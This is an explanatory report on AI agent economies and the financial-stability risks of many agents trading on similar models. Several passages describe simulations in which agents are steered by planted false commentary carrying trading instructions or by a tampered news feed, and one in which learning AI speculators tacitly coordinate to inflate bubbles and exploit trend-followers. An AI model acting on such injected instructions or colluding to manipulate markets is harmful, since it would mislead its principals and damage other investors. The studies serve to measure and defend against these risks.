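# Economic instability and human agency in sandboxed economies of AI agents

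## What a sandboxed agent economy is

An AI agent is an AI system, usually built on a large language model, that takes actions such as purchases or trades rather than only answering questions. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. Agents have begun to shop and pay for their principals, and researchers have started to ask what happens when agents deal mainly with other agents. A sandbox economy is a set of linked digital markets where agents deal mainly with each other, more or less separate from the economy in which people earn and spend. The name comes from computing, where a sandbox is a closed environment for running a program that might do damage.

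Suppose a woman asks her Dot, a personal agent inside OpenAI's ChatGPT, to replace a broken kettle for less than $60. The Dot searches shops, compares models and fills a basket. To pay, it uses ChatGPT Wallet, a feature that OpenAI built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. She reviews the item, the total and the card, and approves the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan. Each approval creates a record of what she allowed, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (2026). The card network then issues a payment token, which stands in for the card and has its own number, security code and expiry date. The shop charges the token, so neither the shop nor the agent sees the real card details, and the shop handles delivery and returns as usual. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) advertises the security check on every purchase, but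 the company expects that people will eventually let agents make purchases without approving each one, and will instead set limits on spending, product categories or time periods.

### Origin and permeability

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes a hypothetical case in which two people want the same holiday accommodation on the same date. Their agents negotiate through a third agent that handles the booking. One knows that its principal cares about the beach, and the other that its principal cares about public transport. One agent gives way, and the other pays it in a virtual currency, which it later spends on a request that matters more to its principal. Agents can make thousands of decisions like these in an instant, so people will often be unable to supervise them as they happen.

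That speed is one source of systemic risk, the risk that many participants or institutions fail together. An agent that overpays for a holiday costs one principal some money. If thousands of agents dump the same asset in the same minute, and their markets connect directly to banks and exchanges, the losses spread beyond the agents. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want some insulation between the agent economy and the human one. They sort possible agent economies along two dimensions.

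Agent economies differ in origin and permeability. An agent economy is intentional if somebody builds it on purpose, for instance for safe experiments, and spontaneous if it appears as people adopt agents. Permeability is the extent to which events inside the sandbox affect the outside economy, and vice versa. The two vary independently, giving four combinations. Projects and products from 2025 and 2026 provide an example of each, though the last example fits only loosely.

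- Intentional and impermeable: Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market in which assistant agents for customers search, exchange messages, receive order proposals and pay service agents for businesses. The restaurants, contractors and customers are all synthetic, so no bad deal can hurt anybody.
- Intentional and permeable: Walmart runs an Agent Gateway through which Muse, Meta's personal agent, finds Black Friday deals for shoppers, according to PYMNTS's *Walmart Turns to Meta’s Muse to Power Black Friday* (2026). A retailer designed this entrance for agents, and the goods behind it are real.
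- Spontaneous and permeable: most shopping agents work a retailer's ordinary web pages, much as a person would. Nobody designed those pages as a market for agents.
- Spontaneous and impermeable: Amazon stops agents from buying on its platform, United Airlines has said it will block them from booking tickets, and some fraud filters decline legitimate agent purchases by accident. Each barrier has its own local reason, and together they separate agents from part of the economy without any overall plan. The separation is far from complete, and the excluded agents have not formed a market of their own.

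Tomašev and colleagues write that a fully sealed sandbox economy would be useless, because agents have to reach people and ordinary businesses to do anything of value for their principals. A sealed market can still teach researchers something, as the Magentic simulation does. In a later paper, *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) describe a "leakage problem", in which an agent market is valuable because it affects the real world, but every channel through which it does so can also let harm out. At the opposite extreme, a fully permeable and spontaneous sandbox is, in practice, just agents taking part in the existing economy. The DeepMind authors think the world is drifting towards something close to that.

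They argue that the drift occurs because permeability is a collective property. It results from human choices, but no single actor controls it. Retail in 2026 is an example. Walmart can open a gateway and Amazon can shut agents out, but neither decision determines how far agents as a whole connect to shops. A retailer that does nothing is open by default. One that blocks agents loses the sales they would have brought, perhaps to a rival that lets them in. More separation therefore requires many firms to accept a loss for a benefit that comes only if most others do the same, which economists call a collective action problem. The share of economic activity that passes through agents also matters, since a boundary that holds for a small market may not hold for a large one.

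The argument here is somewhat strained, because *Virtual Agent Economies* also describes permeability as the controllable design variable and suggests instruments such as separate currencies for agents. Both statements can be true only if "controllable" means controllable by many parties acting together, which the paper treats as hard.

### Whether "sandbox" is still the right word

Tomašev and colleagues keep the word "sandbox" even if the boundary always leaks and nobody is in charge of it. The word lets them contrast this default with alternatives that people could still build. It also leaves room for some separation to arise on its own, where people and AI systems find it awkward to transact, and it reflects their aim that agents should operate safely. These reasons justify "sandbox" as a design goal, but the word is misleading as a description of agents buying things in 2026 because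 it implies walls that mostly do not exist.

Even calling these systems economies may be an overstatement. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) set four conditions for a population of agents to count as a society: individual objectives, shared rules, autonomy, and enough scale and sustained interaction to produce collective patterns. They hold that no existing system meets all four. Agents that negotiate across the open web through improvised channels, with no common protocol or way to settle disputes, do not meet the shared-rules condition, however often they interact. Most of today's shopping agents seem to be in this position.

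A further source of confusion is that people use "sandbox" for three quite different arrangements:

- A simulated market for research. Besides Magentic Marketplace there is *Diagon* (2026), a test system in which agents acting for human or organisational principals trade work such as coding, analysis and document production. Researchers can change one market rule, run everything again and compare.
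- A regulator's supervised trial. A firm tries out a product under conditions that a regulator sets, often with real customers and for a limited time. Tomašev and colleagues expect practice to differ by sector, with high-risk sectors perhaps requiring tests in a sealed environment first.
- A live market with a partial boundary. This is what the DeepMind group proposes. In *Distributional AGI Safety* the designers define, monitor and gate every channel in and out. Agents get outside data through vetted interfaces, and a person checks financial transactions before they take effect in the real world.

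Evidence from one kind of sandbox may not apply to another. A simulation can expose a weakness in how agents trade, but it has no real depositors or suppliers for the damage to spread to. A supervised trial involves real customers, though usually too few to show what happens when everyone uses agents at once.

### How much agents buy in late 2026

Consumer agents that can make payments became widely available only in the autumn of 2026. Meta released one, Muse, on 8 September (*Introducing Muse*, 2026). Six weeks later Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told analysts that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse and that a quarter of them used it daily. Shopping was the most common use, with an average purchase above $200 (Osmonbekov, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, 2026). In Muse's first week, Meta had to ask Stripe,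 its payment processor, to raise credit limits.

OpenAI introduced Dots the same month, at first for subscribers paying $100 a month. On 2 December it opened them to the $20 plan and to Europe (Forlini, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026). American subscribers on that plan also got Wallet, still with approval for each purchase (Ortiz, *Dots opens up*, 2026). Some of what Dots do is closer to haggling than to shopping. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a Dot that notices a recently bought television on sale for $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the owner approves.

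Several companies are also writing protocols, the shared technical rules that let an agent place an order and prove that its principal authorised it. Google developed its Agent Payment Protocol with more than 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal. The protocol uses cryptographically signed "mandates" for payments that agents initiate. Meta is working with Shopify and Walmart on a Personal Agent Protocol, which would let a consumer's agent deal directly with a business's agent. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) found that only 20% of agent orders went through a commerce protocol in the week of Black Friday, based on data from the fraud-prevention firm's own network of merchants.

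Forter also counted 197 times as many agent orders during that shopping week as in the 2025 peak season. The base was tiny, however, and estimates of the current share differ a good deal:

| Source | Agents' share | Measured on |
|---|---|---|
| Huxiu's *美国黑五消费* (2026), a Chinese business site citing Forter | 0.4% of transactions, 0.2% of value | Online purchases |
| Ndidi Oteh, head of the marketing group Accenture Song | Under 1% of purchases | US, Black Friday and Cyber Monday |
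| Manic (2026), in *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* | 1 order in 6,150, or about 0.016% | Black Friday orders |

Manic's figure is about one twenty-fifth of the 0.4% that Huxiu gives. The Forter numbers do not fit together well either. Forter puts the average agent order at $218 and the average direct purchase at $98, so agents should have a larger share of value than of transactions, but Huxiu gives them a smaller one. The shares may be based on different sets of shops. The safest reading is that agents place well under 1% of online retail orders, and that nobody has a precise number. Americans spent $15.6 billion online on Cyber Monday, according to Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026), and 1% of that would be $156 million.

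People take advice from AI far more readily than they let it pay. More than half of Black Friday shoppers used AI to choose, according to Manic, and Adobe found that AI services sent 91% more visits to retail sites on Cyber Monday than a year earlier. Yet Sataua found in *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* (2026) that most consumers say they do not trust AI enough to let it spend their money. Huxiu offers a simpler explanation, that paying online was already easy and choosing took time. Habits could change fast. Lichtenberg reported in *Top AI execs dissect the great uneven adoption* (2026) that Oteh thinks agents might account for 10% of purchases next year, although that is one executive's guess. These figures cover only retail, not agents that trade securities or buy supplies for firms.

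### What agent markets could improve

*The Agentic Economy* (Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues, 2025), an essay from Microsoft Research, makes the fullest case for agent markets. It argues that the main gain would come from easier communication between consumers and businesses. A woman who suspects that another tax preparer would be cheaper may stay with her current one because switching means explaining her finances all over again. An assistant agent that already knows her finances could explain them to ten preparers with almost no effort on her part. If enough customers could switch that easily, businesses would have to compete harder on price and quality.

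The same mechanism has other benefits. Platforms such as Amazon and Expedia charge fees partly because they standardise how buyers and sellers meet, and agents that can find and question sellers directly would weaken their ability to charge. Very small payments become practical when no person has to handle them, so a listener could pay two music services per use instead of subscribing. A caterer whose website has only a basic contact form could use an agent to discuss unusual menus with every enquirer.

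Tomašev and colleagues add another benefit, coordination at scale. Research agents working for different institutions could pay one another for data, simulators or laboratory time in much smaller amounts, and much faster, than grant committees can. Agents could also routinely negotiate compensation over a booking, as in the holiday bargain, which two strangers would hardly ever do themselves. These benefits are attractive whatever happens to the people who now do such work for a living, but they are predictions. *The Agentic Economy* argues from economic theory and examples and contains no measurements of its own.

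The largest gains described in that essay require agents on both sides of a transaction. An agent that clicks through an ordinary website can make only the requests that the site's forms allow, and according to Huxiu, more than 80% of agent orders are still placed this way. Susan Li, Meta's finance chief, expects the market to move away from agents that navigate websites as people do, but she told analysts that adoption would probably be uneven among businesses afraid of losing their customer relationships.

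Much also depends on which agents may communicate with each other. Rothschild and colleagues distinguish unscripted communication, which language models make technically possible, from unrestricted communication, which depends on the firms that control the agents. In an open "web of agents", any agent could deal with any other if companies and governments agreed on standards for trust and security. In "agentic walled gardens", a few providers would decide which sellers an assistant can reach. These providers could screen out fraudulent sellers and insure customers against an agent's mistakes, but could also charge heavily for access. The early signs are mixed. OpenAI takes no cut of Wallet purchases for now, while Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps complete a sale. Huxiu reports that Muse accounted for 47% of agent orders on Forter's network over 90 days, and 53% in the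 final week.

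## How shared models and automatic rules can deepen a market fall

When many agents sell the same shares at once, the price falls, and the lower price can trigger more selling. By contrast, if all of Meta's Muse agents favour the same kettle, shops run out of it and little else happens. Some agents already trade shares for people. Robinhood, an American brokerage, reported more than 150,000 such accounts by September 2026, according to Wang and Saxena's *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026). Nobody has yet traced a market crash to these agents, so the evidence on this risk comes from older crashes, mathematics, laboratory experiments and simulation.

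### The crashes of 1987 and 2010

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, fell 22.6%. Many pension funds at the time used portfolio insurance, a formula meant to cap a fund's losses by selling shares or futures contracts tied to a share index as prices fell. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, puts the value of shares under such formulas at $60–90 billion and notes that a handful of institutions did much of the selling.

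Economists still disagree about how much of the fall portfolio insurance explains. The presidential task force that investigated the crash put much of the blame on it. Sceptics answered that share prices fell in many countries that month, including some where hardly anybody used portfolio insurance, and that the insurers' sales made up only a modest part of the day's trading. In 1990 Gerard Gennotte and Hayne Leland, a co-inventor of portfolio insurance, explained how modest selling could still have done great damage. Other investors could not see that the sales were mechanical, so they took them as a sign that the sellers had bad news and became less willing to buy.

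The "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 was much quicker. American shares were already falling that afternoon when they dropped another 5–6% within minutes, leaving the Dow about 9% below the previous day's close. They regained most of the loss in about twenty minutes. Nearly $1 trillion of market value had briefly disappeared (Ross, So and colleagues, *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, 2026). American regulators traced the drop to one fund company's automatic programme for selling 75,000 index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The programme aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency trading firms passed the contracts rapidly among themselves, which raised the volume, so the programme sold faster.

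The exchange where the contracts traded disputed that account, saying the order was not disruptive. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large orders that he meant to cancel, and said these orders had contributed to the fall. Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues concluded in 2017 that high-frequency firms had made the crash worse but had not started it.

In both crashes, some sellers followed rules that made them sell more in response to the fall or the trading that came with it. Kohli adds a third precedent from August 2007, when quantitative share funds with similar positions all sold in the same few days. Kohli worries that AI-run wealth management combines a common formula, overlapping positions and automatic selling. A few institutions chose the formula in 1987, whereas millions of clients now choose a chatbot, often the same one.

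### How one fall causes the next

Suppose that bad news lowers a share price by an amount p, and that agents respond by selling. Their sales lower the price again, by a fraction κ of the first move. This fraction is the loop gain, the share of a price move that comes back as a further move in the same direction. The agents respond to the new fall as well, which takes off another κ²p, and so on. The total is

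p + κp + κ²p + κ³p + … = p/(1 − κ),

as long as κ is below 1. A loop gain of 0.5 doubles the original move. At 0.8 the final fall is five times the first one, and at 0.95 it is twenty times. At 1 or above the sum has no limit, and the price keeps falling until something outside the loop stops it.

Kohli writes the loop gain as κ = πελα/D, where each part could in principle be measured. Here α is the share of the market that agents manage, π is the fraction of that money under an automatic selling rule, ε is how much those accounts sell for a given fall in price, and λ/D is how far a given sale moves the price in a market of depth D.

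Portfolio insurance shows how ε arises. Suppose a fund has 60% of its wealth in shares and a rule that cuts its shareholding by three times any loss. A 1% fall in the market costs the fund 0.6% of its wealth, so the rule requires it to reduce its shareholding by 1.8% of wealth. The fall in share prices has already reduced the shareholding by 0.6% of wealth without any trade, and ignoring this would overstate the gain. The fund sells shares to make up the remaining 1.2%, so ε is 1.2.

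The formula assumes that a sale twice as large moves the price twice as far. In real markets, the effect of an order grows roughly with the square root of its size, so each extra sale lowers the price less than the last. Cascades then tend to limit themselves, and Kohli's main simulation has no tipping point beyond which the market collapses. Kohli also ran a harsher version, with proportional price effects and a selling rule for every agent. Even with agents holding 20% of the market, the estimated loop gain in that version reached only 0.06, which multiplies a fall by about 1.06. Multipliers of two or five are calculated from the formula, and nobody has measured a loop gain for real agents. In this model, the damage seems to come mostly from many agents selling at once, and less from long chains of reaction.

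Wang and Saxena found a much stronger effect in a different simulated market. They set off a crash of 9.2%, about the size of the 2010 crash, and then added 400 agents that sold when prices fell, as a language model had done in their tests. The crash deepened to 17.3%. If feedback explains the whole difference, the loop gain was about 0.47. The gap between 0.47 and 0.06 is a good reason to distrust any single estimate, since the two simulations differ in how fast agents trade and how the market absorbs their orders.

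The extra fall disappeared when Wang and Saxena added automatic order freezes and hard loss limits, both enforced outside the language model. They found no such limits in the seven published trading-agent programs they examined. However, *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that stop-losses (orders to sell once a price drops to a set level) could go off in many accounts at once and make prices more volatile.

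### Why agents on different models trade alike

Agents can also sell together because of monoculture, where many agents rely on the same few models, data or rules and so tend to make similar decisions. The obvious case is two agents running the same model. Ross and colleagues asked whether models from different companies also resemble each other.

Researchers gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios that varied in the gap between an asset's price and its fair value, the recent price trend, the volatility and analysts' opinions. Each model answered every scenario five times, and the researchers averaged its answers. They then subtracted the part of each model's trades that the price gap alone predicted. Agreement about the gap is useful, because buying an underpriced asset pushes its price towards fair value. The remainder is a response to something else, such as a trend or a story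 about the company. Across many traders, these responses cancel out if they are independent and add up if they are correlated.

Across the 21 pairs of models, the leftovers correlated more strongly the more capable the two models were on general benchmarks. Capability and shared provider together explained 48% of the variation between pairs on one benchmark and 58% on another. Sharing a provider made no detectable difference after accounting for capability. This is weaker evidence than 21 separate observations would be, because the pairs come from only seven models, each of which appears in six pairs. Some of the shared leftovers may also be sensible, since all the models saw the same analyst opinions and a good trader might well react to those.

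The correlation sets a limit to what diversity can achieve. If each model's leftover trading has variance σ², and the average correlation between models is ρ, the variance of the average over N models is

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/N.

Adding models shrinks the second term towards zero but does not change the first. Ross and colleagues measured a single-model variance of 0.021 and a floor of 0.010. By the formula, ten models would reduce the variance to about 0.011, and a thousand would reduce it only to about 0.010.

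Training may be part of the cause. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found a correlation of 0.70 between forecasting agents that run on the same model, so ten agents carried about as much information as 1.4 independent forecasters. The paper attributes this to preference optimisation, the stage of training that steers a model towards answers people prefer. The correlation was higher with that stage than without it, by 0.24 for a smaller model and 0.28 for a larger one. These results are for copies of one model betting on events. Ross and colleagues mention similar training as a possible reason why different companies' models converge, but they did not test it.

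Traders that think alike do not always harm a market. Ross and colleagues also simulated a market in a single asset whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later dropped to 90. With all three language models they tried, the price stayed closer to the true value as they replaced more of the random traders with the model.

The result reversed when every agent read the same false commentary. In each round, the agents saw eight comments, all claiming that the displayed fair value was 25–30% too high and telling them to trade on a lower figure. With only language models trading, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times that of a market of random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models, traded in the right direction only 42% of the time. The test was severe, since real news is rarely unanimous and the comments included instructions on how to trade.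 Still, it shows that the information agents share can matter as much as the model they run on.

### How many independent investors there are

The effective number of independent decision-makers measures this similarity. It is the number of fully independent traders whose total demand would vary as much as that of a larger, correlated group. For N agents whose views have an average correlation r, it equals N/[1 + (N − 1)r]. For ten forecasters with a correlation of 0.70, it is 1.4, as above. With millions of agents, it is about 1/r, and adding more barely changes it.

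Kohli builds r from three quantities. A fraction h of each agent's view is specific to its client. Of the rest, a fraction ρ is common to all models, and the remainder is specific to one provider. Two agents always share the common part, but they share the provider's part only if they have the same provider. The chance of that is H, the sum of the squared market shares. So r = (1 − h)[ρ + (1 − ρ)H], and the effective number is

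1/[(1 − h)(ρ + (1 − ρ)H)].

In September 2026 one provider had 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use, which makes H about 0.66. Kohli takes ρ as 0.48, from the risk floor that Ross and colleagues found, and sets h at 0.4. The inner bracket is 0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66, or about 0.82. Multiplying by 1 − h, or 0.6, gives 0.49. The effective number is therefore about 2.0, meaning that millions of clients would hold views as varied as those of two people.

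The first three rows below are Kohli's. The other two apply the same formula with different values of h, and ρ is 0.48 throughout.

| Case | h | H | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chatbots | 0.4 | 0.66 | 2.0 |
| Models that firms buy | 0.4 | 0.28 | 2.7 |
| Unlimited equal providers | 0.4 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Consumer chatbots, little personalisation | 0.2 | 0.66 | 1.5 |
| Consumer chatbots, much personalisation | 0.8 | 0.66 | 6.1 |

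Personalisation makes far more difference than the number of providers, and h is the input with the least evidence. Kohli assumes it is 0.4 and does not measure it. Chatbot use is also a rough stand-in for money under management. The figure of "about two" therefore depends on these assumptions, but the formula's main result, that more clients do not bring more independence, holds for any h well below 1.

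### What happens when agents manage more of the market

Kohli, an independent researcher, found in a simulation that having only two effective investors was mostly not the reason for market-wide selling.

The simulation runs day by day with 20 large American shares, whose underlying returns Kohli resampled from the years 1990–2022. Each simulated client has an agent that forms a view, adjusts the portfolio, checks its risk and trades immediately. The agents follow simple rules and don't use language models, but Kohli set the correlation between their views to match measurements of real language models. An agent revises its view only when its client talks to it, which happens more often after large market moves. The risk check runs every day and can trigger two rules that each make sense for a single client. Half the agents cut their shareholdings when volatility exceeds a target, and 30%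 halve them once a client is down 15% from the peak.

Kohli's main measure, tail liquidation, is based on how far the agents' own trading pushes the market down over five days. It is the size of fall that only 1% of five-day periods exceed. This was 0.62% when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.41% when they managed 5%, and 2.16% when they managed 15%. The fall therefore grew about three and a half times as the agents' share grew fifteen times. Ordinary volatility rose only from 19.5% a year without agents to 19.7% at the 15% share, so a supervisor who watched only volatility would see almost no sign of the larger falls.

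The absolute levels are not very reliable, since Kohli's baseline gave 141 basis points in this set of runs and 195 in a separate set. Comparisons between runs that share the same simulated market and clients are more reliable.

One of these comparisons set the agents against a robo-adviser, an older kind of automatic investment service. The robo-adviser reviewed each client and checked risk only once every 21 trading days, on staggered dates. The agents produced between 1.47 and 1.90 times as much tail liquidation as the robo-adviser, depending on the agents' share of the market. At a 5% share the ratio was 1.82 ± 0.79 across three runs, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size. Both had identical views, so the difference must come from how often the agents checked and how quickly they traded.

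#### Provider concentration

Tail liquidation did not increase when providers were more concentrated, and it fell slightly in some runs. Among agents that acted strongly on their views, it was 205 basis points with fully independent views and 144 with a single provider. According to Kohli, this is because views mostly move money between shares. An agent that likes one company buys its shares and sells another's, which crowds clients into the same shares but hardly changes the total amount invested. The selling rules, by contrast, make agents sell across all shares at the same time.

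Concentration did matter in a second test, in which Kohli made one provider's agents wrongly pessimistic for five days, as if somebody had tampered with their news feed. The index fell by as much as 105 basis points when that provider served 80% of agents, 67 when it served 40%, and 19 when it was one of ten equal providers. When every provider received the false information, concentration made almost no difference. The index fell 122 basis points with today's market shares and 128 with ten equal providers.

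#### Replaying past crises

Kohli also replayed real price movements from seven past crises and added agents to them. The agents had the largest effect in the crash of early 2020, at the start of the pandemic. Without agents, the 20 shares were down 39.7% at the trough. Agents with 10% of the market deepened the fall by 8.58 percentage points, to about 48%, and agents with 5% deepened it by 6.1 points. At a 10% share, the extra fall was 2.53 points in the 1998 crisis and 1.78 points in the euro crisis of 2011.

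The danger is greatest in fast crashes, because in slow declines the agents did not clearly worsen the low point. In the replay of 2008, they sold early and caused a sharp drop along the way, but they started buying again before the lowest point, which ended up 148 basis points shallower. In 2022, they made no clear difference to the low point.

The replays probably overstate some of the harm. The real prices of 2020 already reflect sales by funds that followed volatility rules at the time, and the simulated agents add their own sales to these. Other investors appear in the model only through a formula for price effects, so none of them step in to buy at low prices. The replays could also understate the harm, because nobody in the model sells ahead of the agents to profit from their predictable orders. The model leaves out bonds, loans and other assets that are harder to sell.

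### Remedies and an early warning

Kohli then tested a range of changes, each against the same baseline, with agents holding 5% of the market. Client welfare here means the risk-adjusted yearly return, and the margins are 95% intervals.

| Change | Tail liquidation | Client welfare, basis points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | 0% (±5) | +3 (±22) |
| More personal views (h = 0.8) | +6% (±3) | +41 (±13) |
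| Strong random noise in each agent's views | +12% (±4) | −226 (±26) |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% (±6) | +40 (±13) |
| Different settings for each agent's selling rules | −52% (±6) | −2 (±28) |
| A cap on agents' daily trading once it exceeds 20% of market volume | −35% (±4) | 0 (±21) |
| Slower trades, varied settings and the cap together | −63% (±4) | +36 (±34) |

Varied settings work because agents reach their selling points on different days, while every client keeps a risk limit. The cap alone was in force on 14.6% of days, but on only 0.7% when combined with slower trades and varied settings. The combination also cut the extra fall in the 2020 replay from 858 to 252 basis points. Kohli repeated the test under 14 other sets of assumptions, and the reduction was between 59% and 70% each time. The gain in client welfare was less robust, so the evidence suggests only that the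 package did not measurably harm clients.

The best single change depends on the rule agents follow. When every agent followed a volatility target, varying their settings cut tail liquidation by 65%, while slowing their trading cut it by 19%. When every agent instead sold after large losses, slower trading cut tail liquidation by 34%, and varied settings had no clear effect. Kohli's simplified theory had predicted the opposite. It covered only agents' reactions to price moves they cause themselves. In the full model, however, volatility targets respond mainly to outside turbulence, which agents cannot reduce by trading slowly.

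Kohli's fragility index is an attempt to predict this danger. It multiplies the market's volatility, an estimate of price impact, and the square root of how much agents' total trading fluctuates, then divides by 1 − κ. Kohli generated 240 artificial economies, calculated the index from the first half of each and used it to predict tail liquidation in the second half. In economies held back for testing, the index explained 56% of the variation in tail liquidation. The agents' market share explained 23%, and provider concentration explained none. Leaving out the loop gain, κ, did not reduce the index's accuracy, which fits the very small loop gains in the simulation. These tests all used one family of models, and the index has not yet been tested on a real market.

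The index needs only totals, so trading platforms could contribute to it without revealing any client's trades. Each would add up its clients' orders, and a cryptographic method would combine the sums with a little random noise. With 10 million simulated clients, a trading cap based on the noisy totals worked as well as one based on exact totals. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, the noise triggered the cap on far too many days.

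### Whether more providers would make markets safer

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two Federal Reserve researchers writing in their own names, reach a conclusion in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* that seems hard to reconcile with Kohli's. They treat a shared model as a common exposure, meaning that a flaw in it affects every agent that uses it. They show mathematically that part of the expected loss in the worst cases remains however many agents join the system. Agents that react to each other multiply the losses further. They argue that monitoring cannot remove this minimum loss, so policy should limit dependence on any single model before trouble starts.

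Their argument is purely mathematical, and its numbers are illustrative. Its strongest claim, that detection cannot work against irreversible harm, relies on the axiom that review cannot catch an irreversible action in time. Kohli accepts that correlated views leave a floor, but says that prevention should target synchronised rules as well as the choice of model.

Much of the disagreement is about what starts the selling. If one provider's model misreads the news or comes under hostile control, Nagaraj and Lee's concern is justified. Kohli's own test supports it, since the damage was more than five times as great with a dominant provider as with ten equal ones. If a pandemic starts the selling, every risk rule registers the same rise in volatility no matter which company built the model behind it, so having more providers would not help much.

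There is still disagreement about what agents have views on. Kohli's agents mostly have opinions about which shares to prefer. If real models tended to agree on selling all shares, concentration would matter for market-wide falls too, much as it did when one provider's agents all turned pessimistic. Kohli notes that there is not yet enough data on agents' trading to calibrate such a model. For the moment, it seems sensible to treat the two problems separately, using varied and slower selling rules for the common shock and several providers for the faulty model.

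### Evidence that models herd less than people

Investors herd when they ignore their own information and copy others. People do this, and it can inflate bubbles and deepen crashes. If language models herded less than people, a market of them might be calmer. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) tested whether they do by repeating, with language models, a 2009 laboratory experiment on 32 finance professionals. Lee also co-wrote the monograph on shared models.

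In the experiment, an asset is worth either 0 or 100, and its price starts at 50. Each trader gets a private signal that is right 70% of the time, sees what earlier traders did, and then buys, sells or does nothing. Four language models replaced the professionals. In the simpler version, the models followed their own signal fully in 61% of decisions, compared with 46% for the professionals. When traders could not be sure there was any news, the models did so in 97% of decisions and the professionals in 51%. The models never herded in either version.

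The result is less comforting given the details in Hansen and Lee's (2026) slides for a conference of the Bank of Finland and the European Systemic Risk Board. The 61% is an average over four models, which ranged from 37% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 98% for Llama 3. The professionals rarely herded either, copying the majority in only about 6% of decisions in the version with uncertain news.

The models acted independently partly because they misjudged the asset's value. In one round, the price stood at 62 after four purchases and one sale. Claude 3.7 Sonnet estimated the value at 70 if its signal was good and 30 if it was bad, as though the earlier trades carried no information. The correct values were 96 and 83, both above the price, so buying was right in either case. When the researchers explained to the models how to maximise profit, the models herded in 47% of decisions, and their average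 expected payoff rose from 3.80 to 14.95 in the experiment's currency. Any firm that uses agents to make money has a reason to give them such instructions.

Herding is also a different problem from monoculture. In the experiment, each agent has its own signal. If a thousand agents instead read the same headline and each acts on its own reading, they may all sell without any of them copying another. Hansen and Lee say that monoculture is outside the scope of their work, so their result is compatible with the correlations that Ross and colleagues measured.

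Other experiments have produced conflicting results. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey, describes one in which models copied analyst ratings they were shown, and another in which optimism spread through a simulated market of up to 1,000 agents until it produced bubbles. The survey found no study that measures herding among agents trading live, though suitable data may soon be available. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) documents 3,505 accounts that traded users' real cryptocurrency for 21 days, all using the same Chinese model, Qwen3-235B. However, the market consisted of twelve joke cryptocurrencies, so it is a poor guide to the stock market.

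### Speculators who exploit the pattern

Agents that buy when prices rise and sell when they fall are predictable, and other traders can profit from that. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes research by Dou and Itay Goldstein on how AI speculators might do so. The model has a few well-informed speculators, a group of trend-followers, and other traders who would correct mispricing but have limited means. The speculators buy heavily together, the rising price draws in the trend-followers, and the speculators then sell to them near the top. The speculators can also profit from a fall by pushing a price below its proper value and then buying back cheaply.

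Human speculators would find such a scheme hard to maintain. Once the bubble is large, each does better by selling before the others. If no bubble forms, nobody can easily tell who failed to cooperate, so little deters cheating. In simulations, speculators trained by trial and error with a planning component overcame both obstacles. They learned strategies that depend on price triggers, without communicating or being told to cooperate. Goldstein (2026), speaking at a European Central Bank forum, described the outcome as a bubble followed by a crash-like reversal, with more volatile prices overall.

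De Long, Shleifer and colleagues showed decades ago that rational speculators can gain by encouraging trend-followers instead of betting against them. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) derives a similar result for learning agents in a cryptocurrency market where a formula sets prices. Dou and Goldstein's findings also come from theory and simulation. Their speculators are specialised learning programs, not language models, and the destabilising strategies appear when trend-following is strong. Agents that follow volatility rules, or expect recent returns to continue, would supply some of that trend-following. Kohli cites research in which language models projected recent returns forward about three times as strongly as human forecasters did. Kohli's simulation doesn't include strategic speculators, so the effects found in the two studies could add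 up in a way that neither model captures.

### Speed

Speed could make each of these mechanisms worse. The economists Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann, whose game-theoretic work Kohli summarises, argue that AI will make financial crises faster and more severe. Agents with the same data decide at nearly the same moment, and each does better by acting before the others. Danielsson and Uthemann's result is theoretical, but Kohli's comparison with the monthly robo-adviser gives a rough estimate of part of the effect. The agents there had the same views and caused 1.5 to 2 times as much tail liquidation.

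In Wang and Saxena's simulation, the three language models behind 400 agents each responded to one false headline by selling the whole position. The agents' orders arrived within a single decision cycle, and the market crashed in every run. The models also sold everything when shown the fake press release that in 2000 cost Emulex, an American technology company, $2.2 billion of its market value in 16 minutes. Human traders reacted over those 16 minutes, so some of them may have had time to doubt the story.

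## How cautious agents can cause a run

A run is a rush to withdraw funds in which each person withdraws because others might do so first, and it can make a sound institution fail. Depositors can therefore have a good reason to withdraw before anything has gone wrong with a bank. Agents that carefully look after their principals' savings could start a run without misjudging anything.

### Why a sound bank can fail

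Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig published the standard theory of runs in 1983. Banks promise depositors their money at any time but lend most of it out for years. This works as long as only a few people want cash at once.

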